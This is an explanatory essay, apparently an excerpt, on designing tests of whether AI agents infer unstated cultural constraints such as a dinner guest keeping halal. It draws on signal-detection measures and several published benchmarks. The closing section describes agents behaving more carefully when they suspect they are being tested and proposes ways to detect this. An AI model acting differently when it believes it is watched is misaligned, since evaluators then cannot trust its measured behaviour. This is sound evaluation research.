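OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform a model's view of what people intend and prefer. OpenAI also added a default on following relevant social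 norms. Care, one of the Spec's five values, includes attending to the circumstances of the people a task affects, so the guest's circumstances matter as well as the user's.

Both companies acknowledge that their models may fall short of these aims. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the revision, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". It also reports that OpenAI dropped most of the detailed rules on style in favour of following users' preferences. Following the user's preferences is not enough for an invitation to the Datuk, because the guest's expectations also matter.

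Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations point to the same answer, so the examples don't show a model what to do when considerations conflict. The prayer note would make a harder example, because the context suggests a halal restaurant, but the user has said nothing about it, asking might embarrass the guest, and the guess is about as likely to be wrong as right.

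## How to measure missed cultural constraints

If every guest in a test keeps halal, an agent that always books halal restaurants gets full marks without inferring anything about the guests. To test whether an agent infers constraints, researchers have to vary the evidence about the guest, keep the rest of the task the same, and see whether the bookings change. The dinner task suits this well because one sentence in an email can change what the agent should book.

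### Five versions of one dinner

In the test version of the errand, the user asks the agent to book dinner on Thursday for one visitor, within a budget. The agent can read the user's mail and calendar and can book restaurants. The visitor signs his emails with initials, since a first name would itself be a cue.

| Version | What the agent can read | Does the guest keep halal? |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | An email from the guest about parking | No |
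| Weak cue | The same email, with an office address in Kuala Lumpur | In some runs |
| Strong cue | The address, and a question about halal food near the hotel | Yes |
| Stated rule | The no-cue email, and "he keeps halal" in the user's request | Yes |
| Opposite cue | The address, and a remark about the pork ribs he enjoyed last time | No |

The no-cue version shows what the agent does by default. It still needs the email about parking so that the agent reads about the same amount. Miao and colleagues included a neutral conversation in their test of measurement units for a similar reason. The stated-rule version shows whether the agent can do the job when no inference is needed. If the agent does well with the stated rule and badly with the strong cue, the difference is due to the inference.

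With the weak cue, the guest could keep halal in about 45% of the runs, roughly the Muslim share of Kuala Lumpur's population. No agent can guess right every time, so a good one will often ask. The opposite cue, where the guest has mentioned what he eats, tests whether an agent treats the address as proof of his diet.

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) used a similar ladder with 2,633 short situations from 75 countries. In one, Sarah starts eating with her left hand at a friend's home. Models judged whether the action in each situation was acceptable when they knew only the country, when they also knew a general value such as hygiene, and when they had the exact rule. In some situations the rule was irrelevant and the correct answer was "neutral". Having the rule instead of just the country raised the average accuracy of the five best models from 43% to 85% on situations that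 broke a norm, but only from 26% to 42% on neutral ones. People who had the rule scored 98% on the neutral ones.

A wrong answer on a neutral item doesn't prove that a model was too ready to apply any rule in front of it, though the models may have been. In one such item, someone shares a meal with a friend who turns up unexpectedly, and the rule is about complimenting the food. A model that calls this acceptable is marked wrong, even though it hasn't imposed a rule on anyone. A false alarm is easier to recognise in the dinner test, because the agent spends the user's money on a restaurant the guest didn't need.

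### Scoring the booking

The agent chooses between two restaurants with available tables. One is famous for pork ribs, cheap, and close to the hotel. The other is halal and within the budget, but it costs more and is 25 minutes away. Either booking completes the task as the user worded it. If the halal restaurant were also the cheapest and nearest, an agent could choose it without considering the guest.

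These choices follow the conditions that Zhao and colleagues set for NormAct. The evidence must be visible, the agent must be able to reach the goal whether it follows or breaks the norm, following the norm must require a different action, and researchers must be able to score the goal and the norm separately. Zhao and colleagues also stored a checked solution for every scene, which guards against impossible tasks. Adding tasks in which the halal restaurant is the nearer and cheaper one would help test the prediction that misses peak when the best literal match breaks the constraint.

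Researchers should score what the agent booked and ignore how it explains the choice, because a model's answers about norms can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 21 models on 3,323 norms, some universal, such as the ban on torture, and some specific to one culture. When GPT-4.1 had to label each norm as universal or specific, it labeled 70% of the universal ones specific. When the models were instead asked whether a norm was specifically tied to a given country, one country at a time, all 21 almost never made that mistake, but some tied up to a third of the specific norms to a wrong country.

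Models that labelled norms correctly also didn't always give correct guidance. Six models labelled more than 97% of the norms correctly, but when a statement misdescribed whom a norm applied to, they accepted the statement or gave other wrong guidance 40% to 42% of the time.

The test should count unfinished errands separately from violations, because an agent that books nothing avoids violating a constraint but fails to arrange dinner. If the agent asks about food, the simulated user or guest should answer truthfully and briefly, and the agent should then continue the errand. The test should score the final booking and separately record how often the agent asked.

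### Testing the four steps

Suppose an agent notices the cue, identifies the practice and knows the rule 95% of the time each, and applies the rule 60% of the time. If each figure is the chance of success once the earlier steps have worked, the chance that all four work is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 0.51

Perfecting the first three steps would raise the overall success rate from about 51% to only 60%, while raising the last step to 95% would bring it to 81%. A developer can't tell from the overall rate alone which step to work on, because an agent that succeeded 85% of the time at every step would also score about 51%. Researchers can narrow down the weak step with further runs, one for each step.

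| Step | What the agent gets in a separate run |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The whole mailbox, and a request to summarise it for whoever books the dinner |
| Identifying | The guest's email alone, and the question of what he may avoid eating |
| Knowing | A question about which menus suit someone who keeps halal |
| Applying | The errand with the rule stated |

These runs have to be separate because asking the model about the guest's diet gives it a hint. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) measured how large such an effect can be. Models were given a user's stored preferences, some of which didn't belong in the answer. In one set of tests, Gemma 4 31B identified 99% of the preferences to leave out when that was its only task. When it only had to write the answer, it used them anyway, scoring 9.4 on a leakage scale from 1 to 10. When it had to label the preferences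 before writing, leakage fell to 1.8.

The probe can also overestimate how well the agent judges while it works. A smaller model, Ministral 3 8B, correctly labelled 84% of the preferences it should leave out when labelling was its only task, but only 19% when it also had to write an answer. So the score for the whole errand has to come from runs without the probe.

A record of an opened email shows only that the text reached the agent's context, not that the agent noticed the cue. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of several tests. In over 90% of attempts at one test, agents saw documentation for a command that would return the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Some may have avoided it because it looked like cheating. A better sign of noticing is that the agent starts searching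 for halal restaurants in the strong-cue version but not in the no-cue version.

The logs of failed errands are still worth reading. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, sorts failures by whether the agent could have inferred the missing detail or needed to ask for it, and by whether it ever treated the detail as an open question. The second distinction matters because an agent that never considered a guest's diet needs a different remedy from one that considered it and guessed wrong.

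Multiplying the probe scores gives only an estimate of the compliance rate. If all three early steps fail on the same 5% of tasks, the rate is 57% instead of 51%. If the failures don't overlap this way but the agent still books the halal restaurant by luck in 10% of the runs where a step fails, the rate is about 56%.

### Why compliance alone misleads

Suppose agent A books the halal restaurant in 90% of strong-cue runs and 60% of no-cue runs, while agent B books it in 70% and 10%. A does better on the strong-cue runs, but much of its success comes from booking halal restaurants whether or not it has a reason to. A test can just as easily reward the opposite mistake of never acting on the constraint. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models accept false claims about a location, points out that a model that always says no is perfect on every trial where no is correct.

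Signal-detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates how well someone tells two situations apart from how ready they are to act. If H is the share of cued runs in which the agent adapts and F is the share of uncued runs in which it does, the sensitivity index d′ is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28.

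| | With cue (H) | Without cue (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 60% | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 |
| Agent B | 70% | 10% | 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.81 |

B is much better at telling the two kinds of guest apart. If A's threshold for booking the halal restaurant were raised until it booked there only 10% of the time without a cue, as B does, a d′ of 1.03 implies that it would book there only 40% of the time with a cue.

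Readiness to adapt has its own measure, the criterion:

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

It is −0.77 for A and +0.38 for B, where a positive figure means reluctance. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a test of when models should use a tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have.

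The agent with the higher d′ can still be the worse one to use as it stands. With the illustrative penalties from the discussion of asking (100 for a violation and 20 for a wrong assumption), and with half of the guests keeping halal, A's average penalty is 11 per dinner and B's is 16, because B misses more guests who need halal food. But if B became as ready to adapt as A, with a criterion of −0.77, it would serve about 95% of those guests correctly and its average penalty would fall to 7. Dong and colleagues found that such a change is possible, at least for simple yes-or-no questions about tools. They trained several models on versions of themselves whose internal activity had been adjusted, which shifted the models' readiness to act without significantly changing their sensitivity.

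Their questions also suggest a way to detect agents that follow a fixed habit. They paired a humidifier and a dehumidifier with a dry room and a wet one, so that each tool was right once and wrong once, and all four questions required the same knowledge. For gifts, researchers could pair wine and a clock with a family in China and a family in Iran. Wine suits only the family in China, and the clock suits only the family in Iran, provided that family has nothing against clocks. An agent that has learned only to avoid clocks will get one of the two clock questions wrong.

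The index assumes that the evidence in both kinds of run follows bell curves of equal width, but Jang and colleagues note that this may not hold for models. It also becomes infinite if an agent never makes a false alarm. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of runs of each kind. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies it to people trying to recognise AI teammates. The corrected d′ depends on the number of runs. An agent that adapts in 70% of cued runs and never without a cue gets a d′ of 3.1 with 100 runs of each kind, but 2.5 with 20.

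*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly every hit rate was close to 100%, so differences in d′ reflected only false alarms. Reports of d′ should therefore include the hit and false-alarm rates.

### Where the scenarios come from

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's *Implicit Intelligence* (February 2026) tests agents in 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. The agent has to discover that the sound is set almost entirely to the right ear and that each earbud plays only half of the stereo signal. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios (±6.8 points) and met 72.7% of the requirements on average.

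Sirdeshmukh and Wetter required that an agent be able to discover each constraint by exploring. A cultural test needs a slightly different condition, because the mailbox may contain a cue but will seldom include the rule needed to interpret it. An agent can learn from an email that a guest keeps halal, but it has to know, or look up, that this may rule out the gelatine in a dessert. The test should therefore use rules that the agent can find in public sources, or score obscure ones separately.

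Because the scenarios were selected using models' failures, the 48.3% does not estimate how often such agents succeed in ordinary use. Software revised each draft scenario until a leading model failed it or a limit on attempts ran out. The final set included only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed completely. If leading models mishandled 50 of 1,000 everyday errands, a test made from those 50 could produce much the same score as a test made from 500 mishandled errands. This selection is useful for comparing models, though it is less fair to those whose failures were used to choose the scenarios. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to draw errands without first checking whether models fail them.

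For *MapSatisfyBench*, Bai, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 500 cases from the anonymised records of a Chinese map service and inferred what people had wanted from what they did next. Somebody who has just arrived by train and asks how to get to a hospital, for example, probably has no car, so driving directions won't help. Bai and colleagues kept an unstated need only if the evidence for it was available before the agent answered, so that agents aren't penalised for missing what they couldn't have known. They also separated hard constraints from preferences that an answer can satisfy in part.

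Among models answering without extended reasoning, GPT-5.3 satisfied the most stated requirements (93%), and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest weighted score on unstated ones (72%). The agents seldom opened the user's profile, which held much of the evidence. But when Bai and colleagues gave two models the profile directly, the models' scores on unstated requirements rose by less than 4% in relative terms. These two models seem to have had more trouble using the evidence than finding it.

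Records like these would be much less informative about the dinner, because they show what the user accepted and include nothing from the guest. If the user keeps the booking at the ribs restaurant and the guest politely eats bread, the record will still indicate that the customer was satisfied.

### Made-up norms

An agent that sends tea instead of a clock may have inferred something about the recipient, or it may have memorised a well-known rule. Researchers can test which by reversing the rule. In a November 2026 study of repeated interactions, Liu and colleagues rewrote 15 real norms so that, for example, "Pay respect to seniors in all situations" applied to children instead. They called every character "Agent 12345" and gave the culture as unknown. A small model's score for manners, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged −0.03 when it had notes from its earlier conversations and −0.42 when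 it did not.

So the model could use evidence that contradicted what it had learned in training, though it still did poorly. With only 15 scenarios, its improvement from one conversation to the next was not statistically significant. A model trained to be polite might also understand some of the reversed norms and still not follow them, such as one that required customers to be rude.

A test can check whether an agent infers customs from context by harmlessly reversing a real one, such as the Chinese taboo on giving clocks. The agent's mailbox could contain old letters from an invented firm whose staff return every gift of tea with an apology and hang every clock they receive in the lobby. An agent that infers the rule will order a clock when asked to send the firm a gift. This wouldn't show whether the agent knows real customs, so the test also needs to include those. Doing well on real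 customs but badly on the invented firm's would suggest that the agent relies on memorised rules.

### Whose answer counts

The test should score the agent on whether the guest can eat pork, not on whether the user meant to rule it out. This is fairly easy for food, because the script can specify what this guest eats, regardless of what most people from his city eat. It also keeps the test from rewarding stereotypes, since an agent that assumes from an address that a guest keeps halal will be wrong when the script says he eats pork.

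Researchers have to ask people from the community how they would feel about a gift or form of address, and those people will disagree. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), pairs of native speakers agreed on 93% to 98% of simple checks, such as whether an item sounded natural. On how culturally sensitive an item was, their agreement averaged 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some disagreements are mistakes. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a test of cultural appropriateness in Arabic, reports ratings of 1, 1 and 5 out of 5 for the same answer about a daughter living with her boyfriend. One rating contradicted the annotator's explanation, which the researchers could tell only because they had asked for reasons.

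Most test builders deal with disagreement among annotators by discarding the disputed items. Liang and colleagues kept the 76.5% of candidate norms for which at least two of three annotators confirmed the proposed label. *NormViz* (2026), which pairs a picture of a norm being followed with one of it being broken, kept only 38.6% of its candidates, after checks that also removed poor pictures. Discarding items makes the answer key cleaner, but if only uncontested norms remain, an agent that applies the majority's rule to every member of a community will score very well.

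A test could keep the items people disagree about, record what share of people would mind each choice, and deduct points from the agent in proportion. If 40% of recipients would dislike a clock as a gift and nobody would mind tea, tea is the better choice, but the clock is a smaller mistake than it would be if 95% disliked it.

An answer key can also be wrong about where a norm applies. ScopeBench gives each specific norm one source country and counts it as an error if a model also ties the norm to another country. For example, it assigns to China the norm against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, a gesture that recalls funerals there. Many people in Japan avoid the gesture for the same reason, so ScopeBench would penalize a model for correctly tying the norm to Japan as well. NORMAD has a related problem, since its source describes only the dominant customs of each country.

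### Human baselines and model judges

A score of 70% is hard to interpret without human scores on the same task. NORMAD's human baselines are small. Given the rule, two graduate students judged 480 situations and were right 95.6% of the time. Given only the country and a general value, three students from each of three countries judged 12 situations per country and were right 91.6% of the time. With only 12 situations, one answer changes a country's score by about eight points. Both baselines also combine several people's answers, which is usually more accurate than relying on one person, while each model answered alone.

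For the dinner, individual people should get the same mailbox and two restaurants as the agent, with some people drawn from the guest's community and others from the user's. People from the user's community are the fairer comparison for an agent standing in for an assistant in Oslo, and the difference between the groups' results would show how much the errand depends on background.

A program can check which restaurant the agent booked, but somebody has to judge whether an invitation is respectful enough for a Datuk. Researchers often give this job to another model, and the choice of model matters. Liu and colleagues had people check the verdicts of two candidate judge models on 60 conversations each, and the people accepted 91.7% of one model's verdicts and 73.3% of the other's. They also found that in 8.3% of 60 successful conversations, the character whose norms the model being tested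 had to infer had revealed one of them.

Arif and colleagues compared two model judges with human annotators on whether advice fitted a norm, and each judge agreed with about 86% of the human labels. The judges were too strict. They rejected advice that people accepted far more often than they accepted advice that people rejected. Random errors can also lower an agent's measured d′. If a judge gave the wrong verdict in 10% of cases of both kinds, agent B's measured d′ would fall from 1.81 to 1.33.

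### How many tasks, and whether the agent suspects a test

A score of 70% on 200 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way, because

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064

Halving that margin takes 800 tasks. Running the same 20 tasks ten times each is less informative than running 200 different tasks, and if an agent always does the same thing on a given task, the margin is 20 points. The index d′ needs even more data. With 100 different tasks in each version, A and B would each have a margin of about 0.4, and the 0.78 difference between them would have a margin of 0.6. Using the same errands in every version helps because each errand is then compared with itself.

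An agent may also behave better because it suspects a test. A mailbox with six emails, one of which mentions halal food, looks staged. Researchers can hide the cue among a few hundred ordinary messages and mix in many tasks with no cultural constraints. They can also compare how the agent behaves when its written reasoning mentions a test and when it doesn't, though an agent can suspect a test without writing that down.

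If suspicion of being tested makes an agent more careful in every version, it will adapt more often both with and without a cue, which mainly shifts the criterion. Suspicion distorts the results more if the cue itself reveals the test. The agent then becomes careful only in the strong-cue runs, and its d′ rises even though it would be no better at noticing a cue in a real guest's email. The opposite-cue version offers a partial check, because a remark about pork ribs looks just as planted. An agent that plays safe whenever it suspects a test will book the halal restaurant there too.
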